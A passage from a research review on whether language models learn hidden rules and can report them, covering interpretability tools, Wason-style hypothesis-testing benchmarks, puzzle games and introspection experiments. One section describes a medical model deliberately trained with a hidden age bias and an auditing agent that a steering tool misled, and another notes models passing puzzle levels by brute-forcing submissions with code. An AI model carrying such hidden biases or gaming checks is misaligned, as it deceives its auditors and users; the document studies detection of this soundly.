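Asking the model for its explanations worked at least as well as any tool when those explanations were true. When they were missing or false, the two gradient-based methods improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 points, and no other tool gave a reliable gain. Gradients measure how much a tiny change in the numbers representing each field's words would shift the balance between yes and no. Relevance patching, a related method, also scores each field's influence. Sparse autoencoders split a model's activations into features that researchers can label, and circuit tracing maps how such features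 affect one another and the answer.

The gains were modest, but the agents improved more at identifying the fields. On a 100-point scale that compares the fields in the agent's rule with the true ones, relevance patching raised the score from 61.6 to 78.4 for models without explanations. The agents often found the right fields but got the thresholds wrong.

To find out why the other tools did so badly, Zhong and colleagues analysed what determined the score each tool gave a field. Whether the field was in the rule explained about 56 percent of the variation in scores for relevance patching and 2 percent for the logit lens. Another 47 percent of the variation for the logit lens depended on which field it was. The logit lens mostly detected that the listing mentioned a colour, for example, whether or not colour affected the decision.

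The tools that worked are the ones that come closest to changing one field at a time. This makes the results less encouraging for anyone who wants to use a model's internals to confirm a rule, because a tester who can choose the inputs can change the fields directly. For a depth-1 rule, the tester could identify the deciding field by taking one car and varying each of its ten fields across its range, one at a time. Pando's agents couldn't do this because they only saw decisions on random inputs. Zhong and colleagues suggest letting agents choose their own inputs as a next step.

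Finding a rule inside a model also doesn't show that the model follows it. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes prompts with three worked examples of one arithmetic rule and one example of another. Classifiers applied to the model's activations detected both rules at once, so a tester who looked for only one of them would have found it, whichever one it was.

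Li and colleagues had more success at predicting behaviour from internals. In their bracket models, some attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text) tracked where the nesting went wrong, even on ordinary strings. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the conflict set. But when the researchers disabled the attention patterns, models with one type of head got worse at applying the nesting rule, and models with the other type got better. The second type was therefore a sign that a model followed the rule, even though it interfered with doing so.

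Disabling attention patterns also reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 percent on average, but it often had large effects on the conflict set. An experimenter who tested only ordinary strings would have concluded that the patterns hardly mattered. The researchers could tell what the heads predicted only because they already had conflict-set results for many models. An attention pattern in a single model would be much harder to interpret without such a reference group.

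Internal tools can also mislead an auditor. Wang, Bau and Wallace describe a medical model they trained to favour aggressive treatment for young patients. Without internal tools, their auditing agent partly identified the bias, scoring about 3 out of 5. They then gave it a tool that pushes the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty. The altered model mentioned lithium, which wasn't in the case description, and the agent began to suspect a bias towards prescribing lithium for bipolar disorder. It never tested whether the patient's age mattered, and it scored 1 out of 5. In another case, the model was biased towards low doses. A tool that reads words from the activations turned up "Asians" and "smaller", and the agent's score rose from 3.4 to 4.4. Each tool produced a hypothesis that could be checked by changing the patient's details and comparing the model's responses.

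### When matching behaviour is enough

Behaviour is the right evidence for a claim about a model's policy, and the remaining uncertainty is about inputs that the tests don't cover. If a model agrees with the leather rule on all 1,000 random test cars, it probably disagrees on fewer than 0.3 percent of the cars that the test generator can produce (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). The figure doesn't apply to cars that the generator never produces. If the model also follows the rule on a conflict set for each plausible rival and in a few unfamiliar formats, and its flip rates for each field fit the rule, it's reasonable to say that the model learned the rule, provided that the claim comes with a description of the inputs it covers.

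This is enough to predict what the model will do with similar listings, or to compare auditing methods by how well they predict it. Checking whether the model's stated reason actually produced the verdict also requires knowing the mechanism, because two models with the same policy may produce the verdict in different ways. The mechanism also matters if the model will be given very different inputs, as the bracket models with the leftover first-bracket rule show.

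Philosophers and linguists have argued about a similar question for decades. Chomsky held that speakers unconsciously have one particular grammar in mind, even if another would produce the same sentences. Quine didn't rule this out, but he wanted to know what observable difference it would make. The usual view is that Chomsky answered Quine, but King argues in *Quine and Chomsky* that he didn't. Quine held that asking the speakers doesn't help if the researchers can't explain what would make one answer correct.

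Quine's demand helps decide which rival rules matter. In Pando, a car's interior is either leather or cloth, so "buy if it's leather" and "refuse if it's cloth" give the same verdict on every possible car, and no conflict set can separate them. A listing with a vinyl interior could separate them, but the designers never decided the right verdict for vinyl, so neither answer would show that the model had learned the wrong rule.

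## Rules that must be discovered within a conversation

A model can also learn a hidden rule from evidence in the conversation, without training. The car model might receive 40 labelled listings in its prompt and then classify a new one. Or it might generate listings, receive a verdict on each, and then output a proposed rule. Its weights don't change, so nothing it learns about the rule carries over to a new conversation.

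Finetuning on listings tests how training changes the model's policy. The model doesn't have to form a hypothesis, because training adjusts the weights whether or not the model could describe the pattern. In a conversation, the model has to work out the rule with skills it already has, so the test measures how well it forms hypotheses, chooses what to try next and drops guesses that fail.

Results from one setting therefore don't carry over to the other. Most of the models that Zhong and colleagues finetuned on depth-4 trees learned them, while agents that saw only ten decisions from such a tree did little better than guessing. Much of that gap comes from the amount of data, which usually can't be matched because 100,000 listings wouldn't fit in most prompts. Conversely, a model may work out the leather rule from three well-chosen cars in its prompt, while a copy finetuned on thousands of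 ordinary listings learns to use price instead. Treutlein and colleagues supplied the same kind of evidence through finetuning and in the prompt, and the scores still differed.

In a discovery game, the model also chooses which examples to test, so it can fail because it never tried the one that would have exposed its mistake. With a fixed training set, by contrast, the designers can include cars that distinguish a rule about leather from one about price. ArticulateRules likewise supplies the labelled strings in its prompts.

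### Wason's 2-4-6 task

Psychologists have studied such games for decades. In the best-known one, Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, tested 29 psychology students one at a time:

1. He told the student that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule about the relation between three numbers.
2. The student wrote down another three numbers and a reason for choosing them.
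3. Wason said whether those numbers fit the rule.
4. The student repeated steps 2 and 3 until highly confident, then announced a rule.
5. A correct rule ended the game. After a wrong one, the student carried on until finding the rule, giving up or passing 45 minutes.

The rule was that the numbers increase. Six students got it right on their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule, and one never announced anything. The wrong rules were nearly all too narrow, such as "increasing by two". Students who were wrong tried an average of 3.7 triples before announcing a rule, compared with 8 for those who were right.

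Wason also checked whether each triple fit the reasons the student had given so far. The six successful students tried an average of 1.79 triples that didn't fit for every one that did, while the other 22 averaged only 0.24. After students learned that a rule was wrong, their next triple still fit that rule in just over half of cases.

### Positive tests and tests that can refute

Psychologists called this pattern confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that the label mixes up two things. A *positive test* is an example that the player expects to fit the rule, and a *negative test* is one that the player expects not to fit. Whether a test can refute the guess is a separate matter, which depends on how the guess relates to the true rule. For the guess "increasing by two", the possibilities are:

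| The guess is | For example, if the true rule is | Can a positive test refute it? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| too narrow | increasing | No | Yes: 2, 4, 7 fits the rule |
| too broad | consecutive even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 doesn't fit | No |
| partly overlapping | three even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 doesn't fit | Yes: 4, 6, 2 fits |

A guess could also share no examples with the rule, but not if both fit the starting triple. Wason deliberately set up the first case, where positive tests are useless. Klayman and Ha argue that positive testing is often a good strategy in other cases.

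In an invented game, the hidden rule is "at least one number is even", the starting triple is again 2, 4, 6, and the player guesses "all three are even".

| Triple | Prediction from the guess | Answer | Effect on the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | fits | fits | survives |
| 20, 4, 16 | fits | fits | survives |
| −6, 0, 100 | fits | fits | survives |
| 3, 5, 7 | doesn't fit | doesn't fit | survives |
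| 3, 4, 6 | doesn't fit | fits | refuted |

After three tests the player might feel confident, but a thousand more triples of even numbers would get the same answer. The fourth is a negative test, but it doesn't refute the guess because the true rule makes the same prediction. Only the fifth test distinguishes the guess from the true rule. If the rule had been "increasing", as in Wason's game, the second test would have refuted the guess, even though it is a positive test.

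Random triples would have tested the guess better than this player did. If each number is equally likely to be odd or even, three quarters of all triples mix the two and so refute "all three are even". The chance that the guess survives four random triples is (1/4)⁴, or about 0.4 percent. A model that designs its own tests lacks the protection that randomly drawn examples automatically give a finetuned model.

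### Language models playing Wason's game

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) adapted the task for language models. Each of its 20 starting triples fits four different rules and is used in four games, one for each hidden rule, making 80 games in total. For example, 97, 67, 37 fits "all prime", "contains a prime", "all positive" and "never increasing". The model alternates between guessing the rule and testing a triple for 45 rounds, and gets feedback only on the triples.

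The researchers tested eleven model configurations, counting three Qwen models twice because they ran both with and without written reasoning. With a plain prompt, success ranged from 6 to 73 percent. Every configuration made fewer incompatible tests than compatible ones. The researchers also tried two prompts based on methods that had helped people. "Think in opposites" instructs the model to pick a feature of the last triple and try a triple that is opposite in that respect. "Dual goal" calls the triples that fit the rule DAX and the rest MED, and asks for both rules, so a positive test of the MED rule is also a negative test of the DAX rule.

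Among the six configurations with written reasoning, average success rose from 42 percent to 56 percent with these prompts. The other five improved only slightly with "think in opposites" (from 19 to 25 percent) and did worse with "dual goal" (13 percent). Some of the results:

| Model | Success, plain prompt | Incompatible tests per compatible test | Success, "think in opposites" | Incompatible tests per compatible test |
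|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 33% | 0.50 | 36% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 41% | 0.14 | 61% | 0.54 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 0.36 | 59% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 0.66 | 78% | 0.75 |

Models that made more incompatible tests generally succeeded more often, but the number of incompatible tests doesn't fully explain their success. Reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success by 8 points even though the model made far fewer incompatible tests, and the prompt helped QwQ-32B without changing its ratio. The ratio is also an imperfect measure of bias here. When the hidden rule is "all prime" and the guess is "contains a prime", the guess is too broad, and only a positive test can refute it.

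*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses games about categories of things, instead of numbers, in which the first guess tends to be too narrow. In one game, the model sees "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", which are all vertebrates, but the hidden rule is "animal". The model has up to 20 turns. In each, it can either propose three more items along with its current hypothesis, or announce a rule and learn whether it is right.

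Across 100 games, the best of the 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, found 75 percent of the rules. The best model without extended reasoning found 41 percent. Between 66 and 82 percent of the tests by models without extended reasoning were positive, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.2-Chat. In 92 percent of its failed games, GPT-5.2-Chat had at some point considered a rule about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a".

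These scores may partly reflect a habit of guessing broadly. The answer in each of the 100 games is one of five categories (animal, plant, food, artifact or body part), and a wrong announcement doesn't end the game. A player that immediately announced the broadest natural category would often win without testing anything. Each model also judged its own proposals, through a separate call, so some of the feedback was wrong. Bertolazzi and colleagues compared a sample of these judgments with human ones and found no clear effect of the errors on success.

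### Rules hidden in puzzles

A puzzle requires a model to apply the rule as well as find it. In *WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models draw a path across a grid from a start to a goal, and hidden rules determine which paths count. When a submitted path breaks a rule, the game highlights the offending cells, so the model can learn about the rules from failed attempts. The test set has 17 private games of 20 levels each. The first few levels of a game introduce its rules, and the later ones are harder puzzles using the same rules.

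Each of 18 models played every game five times, for a total of 1,700 levels per model, without being able to run code. The best, Claude Fable 5, solved 414 levels, or 24 percent. Claude Opus 5 solved 405 and GPT-6 Astra Pro solved 399. A run ends at the first level that the model can't solve within 300 actions, so if a model gets stuck on level 5, the 15 levels after it also count as unsolved. Fable 5's success rate on the levels it attempted is therefore higher than 24 percent.

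To separate discovery from play, Ning and colleagues gave some models the rules. They scored the first five levels of eight public games by how few actions the model needed compared with people, where 100 roughly means solving everything as efficiently as a person who also had to find the rules:

| Model | No extra text | General advice | True rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
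| Qwen3.8-27B after 10 rounds of RL | 15.9 | 20.2 | 47.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 |

Nearly all of the difficulty for the two strongest models was in finding the rules. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on 70 text games with rules such as "lilies grow only on the graves of roses". Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 games without being told the rules and 69 when it was given them. The untrained Qwen model, by contrast, could hardly use the Witness rules even when it had them.

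The RL training used 22 other games with different rules. It rewarded solving levels but not stating a correct rule. On the private games, it raised Qwen's score from 2.1 to 5.4 and the number of levels solved from 67 to 122, so the training helped with rules the model had never seen. But much of this gain seems to have come from playing better once a rule is known. In the table, RL added about 8 points without the rules and almost 38 with them. A smaller Qwen model didn't improve at all.

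This kind of training changes the weights to teach a model a way of searching for rules or using them, rather than a particular rule. Jhaveri and colleagues similarly finetuned Qwen models on tests that a model had chosen under the "think in opposites" prompt. The finetuned models found more hidden number rules without that prompt, and were better at working out which objects switch on a machine.

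Newer models seem to choose their tests better. When Ning and colleagues ran the untrained Qwen3.8-27B on the number game, about half of its tests were incompatible with its own guess, a higher share than for any model in the earlier study with a plain prompt. The Witness scores date from September 2026, and nobody seems to have published higher ones for the private games since. Success on a related test doesn't guarantee a high score. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model reached 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, another set of games with unstated rules, but it solved only 23 percent of the Witness levels. Tools also make a large difference. Opus 5's score on the private games rose from 30.6 to 68.1 with a system that lets it write and run code.

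### Three measures that can disagree

A finetuned model's answers to new inputs show whether it learned the rule. In a discovery game, evaluators can check the rule the model states, the tests it chooses, and how well it applies the rule afterwards.

Studies usually judge success by the announced rule, but they score it differently. Wason told students whether they were right, so a correct announcement was final. Jhaveri and colleagues count a game as solved if any one of up to 45 guesses is correct, even if the model drops it in the next round. Wording can also mislead. Three of Wason's students announced the same wrong rule again in different words, and a grader could likewise fail to recognise a correct rule phrased unusually.

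Good tests don't guarantee a correct announcement. In FalsifyBench, GPT-OSS-20B refuted its own guesses most often, in 59 percent of its tests, but GPT-5.2-Chat found more rules while refuting its guesses in only 50 percent. A model can be good at discovering that its guess is wrong but poor at thinking of a better one. It can also choose uninformative tests and still announce the right rule because that was its first guess.

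Knowing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model can apply it. The untrained Qwen model failed most levels even when it had the true rules. A model can also pass levels without knowing the rule, by writing a program that submits many paths until one works. When Ning and colleagues excluded levels where code had submitted three or more candidate paths in one turn and used the game's response to find one that worked, Opus 5's score with code fell from 68.1 to 55.3. In a number game, a tester can check application directly by asking the model to sort new triples after its last announcement. The new triples should include a conflict set, with triples such as 3, 4, 6 in the game above.

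### Stating a rule with the evidence in view

In Wason's game, the experimenter's rule doesn't depend on the model, so a model that announces "at least one number is even" has learned something about the rule, not about itself. The leather rule describes how the finetuned car model makes decisions, so a correct statement of it could, at least in principle, reflect the model's knowledge of its own policy.

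Anyone who reads the transcript can also work out the rule in the same way. A person or another model could infer "at least one even" from the triples and answers without knowing anything about the player. In their experiments, Jhaveri and colleagues deleted each model's written reasoning before the next turn, so the model had to continue from the triples, answers and earlier guesses, as an outside reader would.

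Researchers can measure how much a reader could infer from the transcript by giving it to a second model and asking for the rule. If the second model does as well as the player, the player's statement is no evidence of special access to its own workings. Asking both models to predict how the player will sort a set of new triples is a better test of such access. If the player predicts its own mistakes more accurately than the second model does, the transcript alone doesn't explain its success.

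## Asking the model to state the rule

When a tester asks a finetuned car model what decides its verdicts, the prompt contains no listings from which to infer the rule, so the answer has to come from the model's weights. *Articulation* means stating the rule, and it comes in degrees. A model might pick "interior" from a list of ten facts but never mention it unprompted, or mention it without being able to state how much it counts compared with price.

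### Four ways to ask

| Form | Question for the car model | What the model has to do | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking from a list | Which of these ten facts decides the answer? | Prefer the right option to the others | 10% |
| Free words | What rule decides the answer? | Produce the rule without seeing it | Depends on how often the model would say it anyway |
| Weights | How much does each fact count, from −100 to 100? | Give the direction and relative size of each influence | Correlation of 0 on average |
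| Self-attribution | Do you prefer leather cars? | Apply the rule to itself | 50%, if half of the models learned the opposite rule |

With k equally attractive options, guessing succeeds one time in k, or one time in ten if the model has to pick exactly two out of five. But options are rarely equally attractive. Treutlein and colleagues found that when the wrong answers to a question about a country were its nearest neighbours, even an untrained model could often pick the right one, because it favoured the country in the middle. So for a question whose answer was France, they took the wrong answers from the countries around Belgium.

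Free-form answers have no fixed chance level, and somebody has to decide which wordings count as correct. When the rule is a function, the tester can ask the model to write it as code and run the code on many inputs.

Random guesses at the weights have an average correlation of 0 with the true weights, but the correlation for a single buyer can be far from 0. The standard deviation of the correlation between n true weights and n random guesses is 1/√(n − 1). For one buyer with five weights this is 0.5, so a correlation of 0.5 for that buyer could easily be chance. For 100 buyers with 500 weights in total it is about 0.045. Correlation also ignores scale, so reported weights of 10, 20 and 30 correlate perfectly with true weights of 30, 60 and 90.

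Self-attribution requires the model to treat the rule as a fact about itself. Betley and colleagues (2025) finetuned models on examples of a behaviour and then asked the models about themselves. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts that a model trained on insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure". Models trained to take risks could also report being risk-seeking. The natural control is a model trained on the opposite behaviour, because a chat model may call itself cautious regardless of its training.

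A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. In ArticulateRules, GPT-3 recognised some rules that it could not write down.

### Five tasks with hidden information

*Connecting the Dots*, from June 2024, set the pattern for much of the later work. Its models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now several generations old. The researchers finetuned them on five tasks without ever showing them a question that asked for the hidden information:

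| Task | What the model had to work out | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | Which real cities five code numbers stand for | 25,225 |
| Coins | How biased each of four coins is | 6,000, each used four times |
| Functions | What 19 named functions compute | 96,000 |
| Mixture of functions | Which two unnamed functions produce the outputs | 6,000 |
| Parity | The values of eight hidden bits | 32,000 |

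The hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The training data gave each one's distances and compass directions relative to 500 known cities. When asked which city a code number stood for, ten GPT-3.5 models named the city correctly 56 percent of the time on average, excluding refusals. They could also pick Paris from a list of five French cities. When asked to pick a common food from five options, with the wrong ones from neighbouring countries, they put 57 percent probability on the right one.

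The 56 percent figure depends on the choice of cities. In earlier trials, when the hidden city was Ankara, the finetuned models named Istanbul, even when the data included distances to nearby Turkish cities, so the researchers chose famous cities. The experiment shows that a model can combine scattered evidence into an answer it was already fairly likely to give, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could name an obscure city.

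The models had to define each of the 19 functions as a Python expression, which the researchers ran to check. GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions but struggled with ones like 3x + 2. Results could differ widely between similar functions. The models correctly defined x − 1 about 65 percent of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. They often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so they seem to have learned that the function adds a small number. An exact-match grader gives these answers no credit, though they would pass a question about what class of function it is. A few failures were unrelated to the functions themselves. When a function's random name began with "py", the models sometimes responded with what looked like Python's internal label for a function.

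### The shuffled-name baseline

A model might sometimes answer "x + 14" because it's a plausible function, even if it hasn't learned the rule. The model before finetuning gives too low a baseline, because it often refuses to define a function it has never seen. Treutlein and colleagues instead took their baseline from the finetuned model. If "x + 14" was the right answer for one function name, they counted how often the model also gave it for the other names.

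Let p(i, j) be the probability that the model gives definition i when asked about name j. The score on the real questions is

s = (1/19) Σᵢ p(i, i)

Suppose the model always answers with one of the 19 definitions but ignores the name. Then p(i, j) is the same for every j, and the probabilities of the 19 definitions add up to 1. The score is therefore exactly 1/19, or about 5.3 percent, whichever definitions the model favours. Asking about only the wrong names gives an average of

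b = (1 − s)/18

which is also 1/19 for a model that ignores the names, and falls to 0 for one that knows every function. If the model sometimes gives irrelevant answers, the baseline can be lower than this.

The 1/19 baseline holds only for the average over all the functions. A model that answers "x − 1" to everything gets 100 percent on that function and 0 on the other 18. So the baseline for the 65 percent on x − 1 is how often the model answers "x − 1" for other names. A model that beats this baseline must have connected names with functions, and since the names are random letters, it can only have learned the connection in training.

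### A wrong answer that may describe the model correctly

In the coin task, models had to say whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. Even an ideal observer needs at least 122 flips to get this right nine times out of ten. Every model preferred the answer "80", so counting right answers would put them at chance. But the models trained on 80 percent coins preferred it more strongly. The strength of this preference, measured from the answer probabilities, let the researchers identify which coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

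The models had also learned the wrong biases. When they predicted flips, they treated a 70 percent coin as landing heads about 82 percent of the time, and an 80 percent coin about 97 percent. So a model trained on the 70 percent coin that answers "80" describes its own predictions fairly accurately, even though it is wrong about the coin. Treutlein and colleagues rescored the answers against the learned biases to see whether this explained the poor results, but the outcome was inconclusive. Scores for free answers improved for GPT-4 and worsened for GPT-3.5.

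### Rules without a name

A name such as "City 50337" might help a model by giving it something to associate with what it learns. The mixture task tested this by leaving out names. Each training example showed three inputs and outputs from one of two functions, without any hint that there were two. The tester then listed five functions and asked which ones could have produced the outputs. The tester marked an answer correct only if it included both right functions and no others.

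A random pair is right one time in ten. GPT-3.5 did better than its baseline at this but was still poor. It was also better than the untrained model at saying how many functions there were. The tester put the question after a training prompt with the outputs blanked out, because this improved the answers. Treutlein and colleagues warn that performance on structures like this one varied a lot between runs and with the wording of the prompt.

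### The same evidence in the prompt

The researchers also gave a GPT-3.5 that had not been finetuned up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt and asked the same questions, without letting it write out any reasoning. It did worse than the finetuned models on all five tasks. On cities, coins and parity, it essentially failed to beat the baselines. Going from 10 documents to 200 made little difference.

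The comparison favoured the finetuned models, because they had seen thousands of relevant examples and the researchers did nothing to optimise the prompts. It still suggests that the finetuned models had already inferred the city during training. A finetuned model could instead recall its training examples when asked and work out the city then, but that seems unlikely if the model can't do so with 200 examples in its prompt.

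GPT-4 did better on average than GPT-3.5 in the four tasks the researchers gave to both. In three of those tasks, it was no better at the training task itself, so the gain didn't come from learning the examples more accurately. In the coin task, however, GPT-4 was better at using a coin's bias, for instance to place bets, but no better at stating what the bias was.

### Reporting how much each factor counts

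In May 2025, Plunkett and colleagues asked models for more detail than the name of a city. They had trained GPT-4o models to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with random weights on five attributes, and then asked the models to report those weights. The prompts were nearly the same as in training. One showed two condos and told the model to imagine being Macbeth, but asked for the weight of each attribute instead of a choice. The researchers averaged ten reports per character. Each report came from a separate conversation, so the model's own choices were never in its context.

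They compared the reports with the weights that the finetuned models actually used, which they estimated from new choices. The comparison is therefore with the model's policy and not with the hidden rule, which avoids the problem with the coins. These are the correlations:

| Whose reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained to make the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
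| The same model after practice at reporting other characters' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The top row rules out common sense as the explanation for the finetuned models' accuracy. If these models had kept some ordinary preferences, such as liking large condos, common sense could have produced partly correct reports. But then the base models' reports would also have matched, and they hardly did.

A correlation of 0.54 is still modest. As a rough guide, if both sets of weights followed a bell curve, a reported weight would have the right sign about 68 percent of the time, versus 50 percent for guessing. At 0.75, that rises to 77 percent. The highest correlation researchers have found when people report their own weights is about 0.80. Noise also lowers the figures somewhat, because 50 choices per character aren't enough to estimate five weights precisely.

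The model practiced on only 50 examples of correct reports, all for characters who weren't in the test. Because the weights were random, these examples contained no information about the test characters. The model must already have had that information and become better at reporting it. The score of 0.54 before practice therefore underestimates what the model could report.

Practice also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had planted. Plunkett and colleagues made up 100 new characters and estimated the weights that the models used for them by default. The correlation between the reports and these weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The reports before practice are less impressive here, because common sense may guide both the choice and the report.

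Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are sceptical of most evidence for introspection in language models, but credit this experiment with strong controls against models inferring the weights from the prompt. They add, as Plunkett and colleagues do, that the models may have stored a description of their preferences during training rather than monitoring their decisions as they make them.

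### Reports that arrive late

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the test on open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All of them learned to choose well, with correlations of around 0.9 between the weights they used and the intended ones. Only the largest began to report its new weights. The reports from the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with the actual weights. The researchers have no explanation for this.

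They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model with better settings and tested it at different points:

| Training checkpoint | Choices match intended weights | Reports match weights used |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

A tester who had stopped at the first checkpoint would have found a model that followed its rules fairly well but could barely report them. The model's choices improved only slightly after that, which doesn't seem enough to explain such a large improvement in its reports. The 0.83 comes from a favourable set-up, since the researchers chose the settings partly for accurate reports. In a smaller set of runs on Google's Gemma 4 models, a model with 31 billion parameters reported its weights accurately, and its reports didn't lag behind its choices.

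Whether a model can report what it learned also seems to depend on which layers store it. When Atkinson and colleagues trained all 40 layers of a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, it failed to report its preference weights. Its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. They suggest that a model can put a preference into words only if the preference appears early enough in the network for the later layers to use it.

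### Models that learn a task and can't explain it

*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, which Emil Ryd posted in early 2026, reports mostly negative results. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They learned four tasks in which they had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning:

- Sorting: put four to eight numbers in increasing order.
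- Subtracted table lookup: find the numbers for two Greek letters in one table, subtract the smaller from the larger, and find the colour for the result in a second table. The instructions never mention the subtraction.
- Hot Square Capture: play an invented game on a 4 × 4 board, where each player has one piece that moves one square at a time. A piece can capture the other only when it moves from a "hot" square, and the hot squares form a checkerboard pattern.
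- Chess: give the first move of the solution to a chess puzzle.

Ryd tested the model's explanations by asking it to justify an answer it had just given and, for every task except chess, by asking it for the rules in a new conversation. Another language model, which had the true rules, graded the responses.

Accuracy rose on all four tasks, but the explanations for Hot Square Capture and chess didn't improve. The models invented rules, such as one that made a move depend on whether the square between the two pieces was hot. Sorting was a partial exception, since both models could often state the rule, though they sometimes described it as alphabetical order. Even this success is doubtful, because increasing order is the obvious guess, and a model that has just written a sorted list can infer the rule from it. The rule was also easy to guess in a version of the lookup task that used addition.

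The four tasks aren't equally good evidence. Hot Square Capture has only 16 × 15 × 2 = 480 positions, counting the two pieces' squares and whose turn it is. A model could memorise a good move for each without learning which squares are hot, and it would then have no capture rule to report. For chess, nobody knows what procedure the model uses, so a grader can check whether an explanation fits the board but not whether it describes what produced the move. Long training on chess also damaged the models' ability to discuss it, and they sometimes answered questions about chess with just a move.

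The lookup task avoids most of these problems. Every example has new tables, so memorising them is useless. Ryd also tested the models on tables outside the training set. A model that gets these right almost certainly computes the difference in some form. If it then can't mention subtraction, it has probably failed to report something it does.

### Letting the models reason first

Models that answer immediately get no practice at putting the task into words. Ryd therefore also trained both models on Hot Square Capture with RL, letting them write out their reasoning before each move. They learned to play, but their reasoning about the rules was incoherent or illegible, and they still couldn't state the rules or justify their moves correctly. Before training, both had said they didn't know the game. Afterwards, Llama gave incorrect rules, and gpt-oss-20b still said it didn't know them.

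The training method makes this less odd. It rewarded the final move, so a correct account of the rules increased the reward only if it led to better moves. A commenter on the post pointed out that there is no reason to expect a model to write "I know the rules" unless writing it correlates with a higher reward.

Another commenter objected that Ryd had tested two small models without reasoning training, and expected reasoning models to do much better. Ryd replied that gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model and was only about half a year old, and the commenter withdrew that part of the objection. The objection about size still stands, and Atkinson and colleagues' results support it, because the Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters failed to report preferences that a larger one could.

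### Why some rules come out and others don't

| What the model learned | Could it state the rule? | Familiar idea? | Has a name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous cities | Often | Yes | Yes |
| x − 1 | Often | Yes | Yes |
| 3x + 2 | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Two alternating functions | A little above the baseline | Yes | No |
| Characters' preferences | Partly, and better with practice | Yes | Yes |
| Sorting | Often, but perhaps by guessing | Yes | No |
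| Subtracted lookup | No | In part | No |
| Hot Square Capture | No | No | Yes |
| Chess moves | No | Yes | Yes |

The models mostly succeeded with ideas they already had words for. Paris, subtracting 1 and caring about ceiling height are all familiar, whereas hot squares were new. The details can be unfamiliar, since GPT-3.5 could also define x + 883 and the characters' weights were random. But familiarity isn't enough. The lookup task used subtraction, a very familiar operation, and the models had read about chess long before they learned to solve the puzzles. The lookup task is the more serious counterexample, because the damage from training makes chess weak evidence.

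A commenter on Ryd's post suggested that a model can learn a rule either as a trait of the character it plays or only as a pattern. Picking risky lotteries is typical of a recognisable type of person, so a model trained to do it may learn this as a trait of its character. Almost no type of person is known for turning Greek letters into numbers and subtracting them, so a model may learn that rule only as a pattern. This explanation fits the cases of insecure code and the characters' preferences, but it can't be complete, because models have also stated things that aren't personality traits, such as the function x − 1 and the location of Paris.

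The number of steps may matter more. Ryd notes that the earlier successes involved single pieces of information, such as one weight, and that nobody had shown a model reporting a whole sequence of steps. The lookup task and 3x + 2 both have several steps. A good test would be to train a model on one-step and two-step rules that use equally familiar operations until it follows both equally well, then compare its statements of the two kinds of rule.

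Names probably help a model state the rule, but there is little evidence for this. Models did poorly on the mixture task, which removed the names, but that task also required them to get two functions right at once, which is harder with or without names. Hot Square Capture had a name, and the models still couldn't explain it. Giving two models the same single function and naming it for only one of them would isolate the effect of the name.

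Ryd suspects that the training was too narrow. Apart from chess, each task had ten phrasings of the prompt, and the models often did notably worse when the task changed slightly. For example, a model that could sort a list had trouble inserting a new number into a sorted one. Treutlein and colleagues used more varied wording and taught their models many hidden facts at once. However, Plunkett and colleagues used a single template for all their training, so varied wording isn't necessary. It may have helped that their question looked almost exactly like a training prompt. A request for the rules of a game in a new conversation is much less similar to anything the model was trained on.

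None of these explanations accounts for the failures on the Qwen3 models. The small models had the same familiar attributes, named characters and examples as the large one. Changing which layers were trainable was enough to improve the 14-billion-parameter model's reports. Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b might therefore have failed at reporting preference weights too, which would mean that Ryd's results have more to do with the models than with the tasks. Training a model that can report its weights, such as the 32-billion-parameter one, on the subtracted lookup would test this.

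## When a correct statement does not show self-knowledge

Suppose a car model passes every behavioural test for the leather rule, and when a tester asks what decides its answers, it replies "the interior". It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. The model follows the leather rule.
2. The model states that it follows the leather rule.
3. Therefore, the model knows that it follows the leather rule.

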